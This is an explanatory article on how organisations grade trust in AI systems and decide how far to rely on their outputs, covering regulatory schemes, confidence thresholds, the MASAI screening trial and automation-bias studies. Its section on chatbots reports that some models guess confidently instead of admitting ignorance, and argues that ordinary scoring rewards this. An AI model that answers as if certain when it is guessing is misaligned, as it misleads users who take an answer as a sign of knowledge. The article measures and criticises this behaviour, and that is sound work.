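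In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which participants in a drug trial are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose. The model's influence is high because nothing else determines who goes home, and the consequence of a wrong prediction is high because someone could have the reaction far from medical help. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrongly filled vial could also do serious harm, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample of vials before releasing a batch. That check gives the model less influence, so its overall risk is lower.

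The company grades the risk itself, though the FDA encourages it to discuss its plans early and can dispute its conclusions later. A grade alone doesn't permit any use of the model. Higher risk requires stricter performance criteria, more oversight and more detailed documentation, and the company still has to show that the model meets those criteria. The scheme therefore separates the risk of a use from the evidence that the model can be trusted for that use, which many risk tiers don't do.

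In the final step, the company can also change how much it relies on the model. If the model isn't credible enough, the company can improve it, gather better evidence or add controls. The company can also reduce the model's influence by using other evidence alongside it. In the first example, it could have a doctor examine each participant before sending anyone home.

The FDA took its concepts of the question, the context of use and model risk from an engineering standard for medical devices. That standard was written for models built on physics, such as a simulation of stress in an implant. The concepts transfer well because they concern the decision. The evidence is harder to transfer. Known physical laws give engineers some reason to trust a simulation outside the tested cases, but they have no such reason to trust a neural network there.

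The document came out in January 2025 as a non-binding draft marked "Not for Implementation", and its future is uncertain. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that senior staff turnover had made it unclear how quickly the agency's AI strategy would advance. In November, the FDA (2026) said a key priority was to advance a regulatory framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" under an executive order. The draft isn't aimed at products like the hospital's scan model, which the FDA would regulate as a medical device. For devices that use generative AI, the agency is seeking comments on an approach that RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes as competency-based.

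### Three stages of clinical authority

An April 2026 proposal comes closer to a scale of trust levels for a hospital. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that an AI system should earn each extension of its authority through accumulated evidence. They propose three stages:

- *Monitoring and alerting.* The system looks for discrepancies and suspicious cases but doesn't intervene.
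- *Validated recommendation support.* Once there is enough evidence of reliability, it can suggest wording, point out mismatches and set priorities, while people can still review its output.
- *Limited direct participation.* After convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour, it can act in clearly defined uses under continued supervision.

The hospital's model could start by flagging scans where it disagrees with the radiologist's report. It could then suggest a reading order, and later close cases from fixed machines while radiologists reread a sample. At each stage, the grade specifies what the system may do given the evidence so far, as a trust level should.

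Zabolotnii and colleagues don't specify how much evidence is enough. They list 16 measures, including the share of outputs that reviewers change, the average review time and the share of actions that stay within the system's permitted limits, but they set no thresholds and describe the measures as a framework for later validation. They report no trial or patient data, so nothing yet shows that hospitals using these stages would make better decisions. Zabolotnii and both colleagues list the company healthPrecision as an affiliation, which is another reason to want independent tests.

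Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. Reviewers might change only 1% of outputs because the system is nearly always right, or because they have stopped checking them. A hospital that raised the system's trust level because of the low figure could be mistaking its staff's inattention for accuracy. To find out, it would need to compare a sample of outputs with confirmed diagnoses, as in the tests described earlier.

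### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government converts a score directly into rules about human involvement. Since 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire of about a hundred questions from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The department fills it out itself and publishes the results.

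The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its effects and the data. A department gets more points if the decision affects people's health or livelihood, or if its effects are hard to reverse. Opacity also adds points, whether the algorithm is a trade secret or is difficult to explain. The total is the *raw impact score*.

A second set of questions covers safeguards, such as consulting affected groups, testing the data for bias, keeping an audit trail and letting people challenge decisions. The department can deduct 15% from the raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The table gives the main consequences as the rules stood in 2025.

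| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system alone | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Head of the department |
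| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a housing benefit. To keep the numbers simple, let the maximum be 200 risk points and 50 safeguard points. The system gets 110 risk points, or 55%, which would put it at Level III. The department earns 41 safeguard points, or 82%, so it deducts 15% from the risk score, or 16.5 points. The final score is 93.5, or about 47%, which puts the system at Level II and now allows it to decide applications without a person.

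If the department had earned 39 safeguard points, or 78%, it would have deducted nothing, the system would have stayed at Level III, and a person would have had to make every final decision. A difference of two points out of 50 therefore determines whether applicants get a human decision-maker. The deduction can have this effect for any system with a raw score between just over 50% and about 59%.

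The assessment measures risk, but systems at its lower levels get a high degree of trust. Lower stakes justify some of that trust, but the score doesn't reflect how often a system makes mistakes. Two benefit systems with the same design, data and effects could receive the same score even if one made ten times as many mistakes. The department depends on the directive's separate testing and monitoring requirements to find the worse system.

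### Autonomy levels for software agents

A scale by Feng and colleagues describes the autonomy of companies' AI agents by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the scale and summarises its five levels. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent |
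|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator, who directs every action | Pays an invoice when told to |
| L2 | Collaborator, who plans and acts with the agent | Prepares some payments while the user handles others |
| L3 | Consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences | Runs the process but asks which suppliers to pay first |
| L4 | Approver, whom the agent asks only in specified risky situations | Asks before paying more than £10,000 |
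| L5 | Observer, who can only monitor | Pays everything while the user watches a log |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that asks permission for everything, or a poor one that never asks. The autonomy level by itself therefore gives a company no reason to trust an agent.

### ARC's risk tiers

Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute designed ARC to help companies decide which controls each agent needs. The company scores its agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. Nine of them cover the agent's autonomy, the scope of its decisions, how its actions build on one another, what it may do, which systems it can reach, how many people it could harm, what it remembers, whether its actions are reversible, and whether it controls other agents. The other three cover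 how sensitive its data are, what it could infer by combining them, and how they could leak.

The agent goes into Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or if its autonomy level is L5. It goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and into Tier 1 if every score is 1. Tier 1 calls for basic controls such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on behaviour and a way to shut the agent down. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require the company's board to approve the agent.

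Liu and colleagues applied the rules to a typical agent of each of seven kinds.

| Agent | Autonomy level | Dimensions scored 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous agent | L5 | Autonomy, linked actions, memory, data sensitivity | 2.33 | 3 |
| Agent that uses outside tools | L3 | System reach, data leaks | 2.08 | 3 |
| Robot or vehicle | L5 | Autonomy, permitted actions, scale of harm, reversibility | 1.92 | 3 |
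| Decision support | L1–L2 | Data sensitivity | 1.42 | 3 |
| Payments and purchasing agent | L3 | None | 1.25 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | None | 1.17 | 2 |
| Code autocomplete | L1 | None | 1.17 | 2 |

They say averaging helps separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but under their rules it can't. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in a higher tier. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score and the agent's autonomy level.

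This makes the lowest tier almost unreachable. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of the twelve scores, only one leads to Tier 1, and more than 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly across these combinations, but none of the seven examples reached Tier 1 either. One was a code autocomplete tool that can't change a file unless a programmer accepts its suggestion. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues expect such tools to be in Tier 1.

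They anticipate the objection that the framework is too restrictive and might discourage useful products. They cite voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a valuable product with high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk features should offset one high-risk feature, and that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards. The first point is a good argument against averaging, as the scored scales showed, but it doesn't justify giving the same controls to an adviser that reads regulated data and an agent that acts on its own. A company that puts nearly everything in the top tier also learns little about which agents its board should examine first.

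### Uses and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, grades uses of AI rather than the quality of systems. It bans some uses, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring and hiring, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and leaves most uses alone. Providers usually classify their own systems, and those with high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Classification also depends on reliance. A system for a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does narrow preparatory work, unless it profiles people. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, which the National Law Review described that month, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August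 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

### How the grades respond to a human check

One way to test whether a scheme measures trust or only risk is to change the trust level and see whether the grade changes too. In the earlier example, the hospital has a radiologist read the scans its model marks "normal" instead of letting those marks close the case. The table applies each scheme's logic to that change, although most of the schemes don't legally cover the hospital.

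| Scheme | What the grade measures | Effect of the extra check |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI levels | Authority | Falls from Level 3 to 1B if the vendor also removes automatic reports, or to 2A if it doesn't |
| EASA's assurance levels | Severity of a failure | May fall if the check reliably limits the harm |
| FDA's model risk | Reliance and harm combined | Falls, because the model has less influence |
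| Zabolotnii and colleagues' stages | Authority earned through evidence | Falls from the third stage to the second |
| Canada's assessment | Risk, with a deduction for safeguards | May fall slightly; a Level III or IV system becomes permissible |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Autonomy | Falls from L5 to L1 or L2 |
| ARC's tiers | Risk | None, because patient data are regulated and score 3 |
| EU AI Act's classes | Risk of the use | Usually none |

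A grade that doesn't change can still be useful. The hospital can use ARC's top tier as a reminder that a leak of patient data would be serious however many radiologists read the scans, but not to decide whether it needs the radiologists. Only the proposal by Zabolotnii and colleagues makes a higher grade depend on the system's own record, and it is also the least tried of the schemes. The others need a separate judgement about the evidence. The aviation and drug schemes provide for one, but an autonomy level alone doesn't.

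### Box-ticking and gaming

Critics of such schemes can point out that the organisation grading a system is usually the one that wants to use it, and that a lower grade saves money. The Canadian department with 39 safeguard points, for example, has a reason to find two more, and might do so by writing down an appeal procedure that few applicants will use.

In ARC, a single judgement can change an agent's tier, even when nobody is trying to cheat. The rubric gives the highest score for permitted actions to agents with full authority to carry out transactions. Liu and colleagues describe their payments and purchasing agent as carrying out transactions autonomously, yet they score it 1, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. A score of 3 would have moved it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and a company hoping to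 avoid outside validation would have twelve opportunities to interpret it in its own favour.

Better rules can reduce the problem. EASA's instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt gives companies less to gain from ambiguity. Canada's publication requirement lets outsiders dispute an answer. Under the FDA's draft, a company writes its plan before carrying it out and reports any departures, so it can't quietly choose performance criteria that its model has already met. Canada could also remove the jump at 80% by making the deduction proportional to the safeguard points. The department's final score would then be 48.6% with 39 points and 48.2% with 41, and the system would be at Level II either way. There would still be a boundary at 50%, but two points would rarely move a system across it.

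Without grades, companies would still have a motive to make their systems look safe, and outsiders would have fewer fixed questions for checking their claims. The objection that companies game the grades is strongest against questionnaires that nobody outside the organisation checks. It is weaker where a regulator can examine the test results and refuse approval.

### When the human check is only nominal

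Several schemes relax their requirements, or grant permission, because a person reviews the output. But a benefits officer who has to make 300 decisions a day may approve whatever the system recommends. The department would then satisfy Canada's rule for Level III even though, in practice, the system would be making the decisions.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases, and the reviewer never spoils a correct output. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 99% of the final decisions are right. If the reviewer catches only 10%, 95.5% are right, so about one decision in 22 is wrong instead of one in 100. Both arrangements would receive the same autonomy level because both have a human in the loop.

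EASA recognises this and warns authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants them to ask how the person receives alerts, what training they have, how they can override the system and whether their role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. These questions are more useful than asking whether a reviewer exists, but the answers still rely on someone's opinion of how a reviewer would behave.

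An organisation can test the reviewers directly. The hospital could slip scans with known tumours, wrongly marked "normal", into the radiologists' ordinary work. By the rule for failure-free tests, 14 catches in a row would support a catch rate above 80% with 95% confidence. The planted errors would have to be rare and hard to recognise as tests, because radiologists who expect many errors will probably look harder than usual. The hospital would also have to correct each planted mark before it could affect a patient.

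If the radiologists miss most of the planted errors, the hospital should grade the system as if it were acting alone. The hospital then has to either meet the evidence requirements for that level or give the radiologists enough time to do the check properly.

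## How far workflows and people rely on single outputs

After a hospital sets a trust level for its scan model, it still has to decide how to handle each mark the model makes. A level that allows spot checks doesn't specify which marks to check, and a level that treats marks as advice leaves each radiologist to decide whether to follow them. An organisation can make these choices by rule, using software that sends doubtful outputs to a person, or leave them to the people who see the outputs.

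### Accepting an output by rule

Many models give each output a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the output is to be right. If the score is calibrated, 98% of the outputs with a score of 0.98 are right. A workflow can then accept outputs above some threshold and send the rest to a reviewer.

The usual threshold bears the name of the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-recognition machine should decline to name a character. Let *c* be the calibrated confidence, *R* the cost of a review and *E* the cost of an error. Accepting an output costs (1 − *c*)*E* on average, because the output is wrong with probability 1 − *c*. Reviewing it costs *R*. Accepting is at least as good when (1 − *c*)*E* ≤ *R*, which gives

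*c* ≥ 1 − *R*/*E*.

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 50, the confidence threshold is 0.98. Accepting an output with a confidence of 0.99 costs the hospital 0.5 on average, which is less than the cost of a review. At 0.90, accepting costs 5 on average, so reviewing is cheaper. This is Coleman's rule applied to one output at a time. Accepting a right output saves 1 and accepting a wrong one costs 49 more than reviewing it, so the odds that the output is right must be at least 49 to 1 for accepting to be worthwhile.

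A good score can save a lot compared with treating every output alike. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, each accepted error costs 50, and each review costs 1. Accepting every output costs 2,500, and reviewing every output costs 1,000. Suppose the score separates 800 scans on which the model is right 99.5% of the time from 200 on which it is right 77% of the time. If the hospital accepts the outputs for the 800, four of which are wrong, and reviews the other 200, the total cost is 400.

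Chow's rule assumes that a review always finds the error. If reviewers catch only a share *r* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *R*/(*rE*). With a catch rate of 80% it falls slightly, to 0.975, but with 10% it falls to 0.80. In the second case the hospital accepts more outputs without review, even though they are no safer, because reviews catch too few errors to justify their cost. An output at 0.90 costs 5 on average without a review and 5.5 with one. A hospital in that position should probably improve its reviews before using the formula to drop them.

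### Checking the score

How well the threshold works depends on how well the scores are calibrated. The hospital can check calibration by grouping past outputs by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its outputs that were right. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Scans | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or higher | 600 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
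| 0.90 to 0.98 | 300 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Below 0.90 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of scans, is 0.023. A vendor could present this figure, known as the *expected calibration error*, as a good result. But the largest gap is in the top group, the only one the hospital accepts without review. If the stated confidence were accurate, those 600 scans would contain six errors and cost 300. They contain 24 and cost 1,200, twice as much as reviewing all 600.

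The hospital can correct this by replacing the score with the observed share of correct outputs. The top group then gets 0.96 and goes to a reviewer. By the rule for failure-free tests, the hospital needs 149 cases from a group without an error to show with 95% confidence that the group's share of correct outputs exceeds 0.98. It should also check the scores for its portable machines separately, as it did with accuracy.

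### One radiologist or two

A Swedish trial has tested a workflow of this kind on more than 100,000 women. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used an AI system, Transpara, to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four screening sites randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for.

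In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |
| Highest 1% of examinations | Two, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false | Yes |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they chose to display them, which they were told to do only at the end of a reading. The software failed for 342 examinations, and two radiologists read each one in the usual way.

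*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. They cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round, or within two years of a woman's last round. These are the best available measure of what screening missed. They make up about a quarter of all breast cancers, according to *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (Goh, Goh and colleagues, 2025). The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

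| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

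The AI-supported workflow used 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per thousand women, with almost the same number of false alarms. Few uses of AI have evidence this good.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the trial, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that the rate fell. It was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did so. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", but an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

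Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer surfaced in the following two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones were either tumours found several years early or tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues give some evidence that they were found early. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of *in situ* cancer, the kind that most often turns out to be harmless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

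### What MASAI says about the scan model

MASAI supports a more cautious arrangement than the one the hospital is considering. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the AI, Transpara, only removed the second reader. The trial is therefore good evidence for dropping the second reading of low-risk scans, but very little evidence for archiving scans without a radiologist's review when the AI marks them "normal".

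The trial also used the AI both to choose the number of readers and to mark suspicious areas for them. The marks may have contributed more than the triage to finding the extra cancers, so a hospital that copied only the triage might not find them. Its radiologists might also be less practised than the 16 in the trial, 11 of whom read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

Transpara's score ranks examinations instead of giving a probability, so it is not a confidence score in Chow's sense. The software is set to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, so a cut-off at 10 fixes how many get two readers, regardless of the risk in the rest. To set a cut-off by weighing missed cancers against extra readings, a screening programme would need to know how often, at each score, a second reader finds a cancer that the first one missed. If missing a cancer were 5,000 times as bad as doing an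 extra reading, a second reader would be worthwhile at any score where that happened more than once in 5,000 examinations.

An update to an AI model can change how many cases fall below a fixed cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a model for mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. If a programme had kept its cut-off at 10, the share of these cancers below it would have halved, from 12.9% to 6.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. This update happened to help, but a programme would have known that only by comparing the two versions.

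Adding AI as a third reader is a safer way to use it in the same workflow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) contrasts MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. The AI could only add a check, and it couldn't influence the first two readings. However, this design saves no reading time, which was a major aim of MASAI.

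### When a model guesses

A chatbot often gives no confidence score. The user sees either an answer or "I don't know", and may reasonably treat an answer as a sign of confidence. That sign is less reliable the more often the model guesses.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions, which it launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the *hallucination rate* as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. The rest of those responses are partial answers and refusals, so a model with a rate of 100% never admits ignorance.

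Rates differ widely among leading models. On the current version of the questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort each have a rate of 4%. In September, before the latest revision of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. Rates can also change quickly within one company's products, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%.

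High accuracy doesn't rule out frequent guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its responses were wrong, somewhat more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

An imaginary cautious model might get 60% of questions right and give wrong answers to 4% of the rest, declining the others. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give 16 wrong answers and decline 384, while Fable 5.2 would give about 120 wrong answers and decline about 90, if partial answers count as declining. An answer from Fable 5.2 would therefore have a 13% chance of being wrong, against less than 3% for the cautious model. If looking up a declined question counts as 1 unit of harm and acting on a wrong answer counts as 50, the total is about 6,090 for Fable 5.2 and 1,184 for the cautious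 model. If a wrong answer counts as only 2, Fable 5.2 does better, with a total of 330 against 416. The best model for a student brainstorming quiz questions may therefore not be the best one for a pharmacist checking a dose.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames ordinary scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With the hospital's costs, that chance must be at least 98%. A developer who trains a model to do well on ordinary tests is therefore training it to answer at a much lower chance of being right than a careful user needs.

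These rates show that a fluent answer is weak evidence of knowledge, and that the strength of that evidence varies by product. They come from factual recall, so they don't transfer to scans or to tasks where the model can look things up. They also don't measure how well a model's numerical scores are calibrated, since a model could guess often and still give well-calibrated probabilities for its guesses. The trust a workflow places in a model should be based on a record of checked outputs, not on how readily the model answers.

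### How people judge a system

When no rule determines how far to rely on an AI system's output, people have to decide for themselves. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how they do this. It distinguishes a system's *actual trustworthiness*, which nobody can observe directly, from its *perceived trustworthiness*, which a user infers from cues such as accuracy figures, single outputs, the look of the interface, a company's logo and a colleague's opinion. Perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness only if four conditions hold.

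| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue indicates how trustworthy the system is | Radiologists judge the model by its polished interface |
| Availability | Users can get the cue | The vendor doesn't publish results for portable machines |
| Detection | Users notice it | The results are behind a link that nobody opens |
| Utilisation | Users interpret it correctly and give it the right weight | One memorable error outweighs a test on 2,000 scans |

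The first two conditions depend on the system and its suppliers, and the last two depend on the user. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy when trust has gone wrong. Radiologists can't use training in interpreting error rates if the vendor keeps those rates secret, and publishing more figures won't help if nobody reads them.

Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that the last condition is often not met. A few personal experiences with a system seem to influence lay people more than large-scale tests do, and early errors count for more than later ones. People may never regain trust in a model whose only error of the year comes on the first morning, even though they would forgive the same error in December.

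Schlicker and colleagues measure a system's actual trustworthiness against each user's own standards, so it also depends on the user. In their example, two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want a skin cancer detector that is right at least 90% of the time. The detector is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the person with light skin, and a single accuracy figure would mislead at least one of the two.

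Someone who knows that a model is wrong 5% of the time still has the harder task of deciding whether the output on the screen is one of the errors. For that, users need cues that vary from one output to the next, such as a calibrated score or their own view of the image. The theory is conceptual, and its designers did not test it in an experiment.

### Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

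People can err by accepting wrong outputs (over-reliance) or rejecting right ones (under-reliance). The overall acceptance rate measures neither. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist accepts 950 marks. The radiologist may have accepted exactly the right ones, or may have rejected one mark in 20 at random and so accepted about 47 wrong ones. Researchers therefore often plant errors, as the hospital could when testing its radiologists.

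Sánchez's October 2026 review of experiments on doctors found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the doctors presumably saw a better answer from GPT-4 and kept their own, though others may have asked it poor questions. GPT-4 is now an old model, but doctors who ignore a model's answers wouldn't benefit from a better one.

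Other studies in the review found the opposite error, too much reliance on AI. Doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Radiologists' accuracy dropped sharply when an AI system gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. So a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough, perhaps because it doesn't help people recognise a particular mistake.

Reliance may also wear down the skill people need to catch errors. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate study, the share found by doctors working without such software fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% after they had used it routinely. The second study compared two periods, so another change between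 them may explain the drop. If the effect is real, it matters for any workflow that falls back on a person working unaided, as MASAI's did when its software failed.

Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit in detection tasks much stronger than the evidence of harm, which comes from single studies or weaker designs. The review is also limited because one person selected the studies and did not aim to include every relevant study.

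Earlier experiments better show the size of the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
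| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still erred more than half the time. If a hospital's reviewers caught errors at these rates and never changed a correct output to a wrong one, a model that is right 95% of the time would lead to correct decisions 97.3% of the time with the most experienced reviewers and 96.0% with the least experienced. The same calculation gave 99% with the 80% catch rate assumed earlier.

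Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. Across several experiments, about 3,800 people predicted New York apartment prices using a model. Some could see how a simple model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were better at predicting what the model would do, but they were no better at following it when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The extra information was accurate, unlike the misleading explanations in the bail experiment, but it may have overloaded them.

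Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. This fits the GPT-4 trial, in which the doctors with AI did much worse than the AI by itself.

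MASAI doesn't contradict this average, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no AI-only group. It also left less to each person's judgement, because a rule assigned the readers and radiologists had to look at the image before displaying the AI's marks. Sánchez similarly describes good reliance as forming a view first, treating the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigating any disagreement, but offers this as a concept rather than a finding. MASAI can't show how much looking at the image first contributed, because every radiologist in the AI group had the same instructions and could see the risk score throughout.

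### Whether labels improve reliance

A trust level, grade or certificate is another cue, one that Schlicker and colleagues call *secondary* because it comes from someone else's assessment and not from the system. Such cues save users a lot of work, and most users couldn't do the assessment themselves. But a certifier may have relied on figures the developer selected, and its standards may differ from the user's. A radiologist who sees "authentic trust" or "level 3" on a product can't tell from the label whether anyone tested it on portable machines.

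Research on attitudes suggests that assurances raise trust. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) reports an experiment in which 320 people rated descriptions of decisions made with AI, such as planning a meal or setting a prison sentence. They rated a process as more trustworthy if the description promised information about how the developers had trained and tested the model. The participants never saw that information, so the promise alone raised their trust, even though the model's accuracy figure might have been terrible. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, this trust was unwarranted because the model's quality had not produced it.

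Wording can have a similar effect. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024), more than 450 people from over 30 countries compared imaginary AI products. Each product had several descriptions, some technical and some closer to the excited tone of news articles, and the description affected how some people judged the same product.

In Scharowski and colleagues' survey of 302 people (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023), a certification label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Increasing trust is only part of what a label should do, because a label that raises trust in every product carrying it will also raise trust in those that don't deserve it.

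Whether a label that reduces checking helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a label leads reviewers to accept 90% of all outputs without a check instead of 80%. With the values used for Chow's rule, each extra right output they accept saves 1 unit and each extra wrong one loses 49. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, the label saves a net 75 units per 1,000 outputs. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same change loses 150.

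An experiment on trust labels would have to vary both the label and the model's real accuracy, then count the right and wrong outputs that people accept. A useful label would make people accept more outputs from the more accurate model and check more from the less accurate one. Surveys of trust can't show this because they don't give people wrong outputs to accept. A hospital could run a small version by giving half its radiologists a page stating the model's trust level and the conditions under which it fails, giving the other half only the vendor's certificate, and planting the same errors in the model outputs that both groups review.
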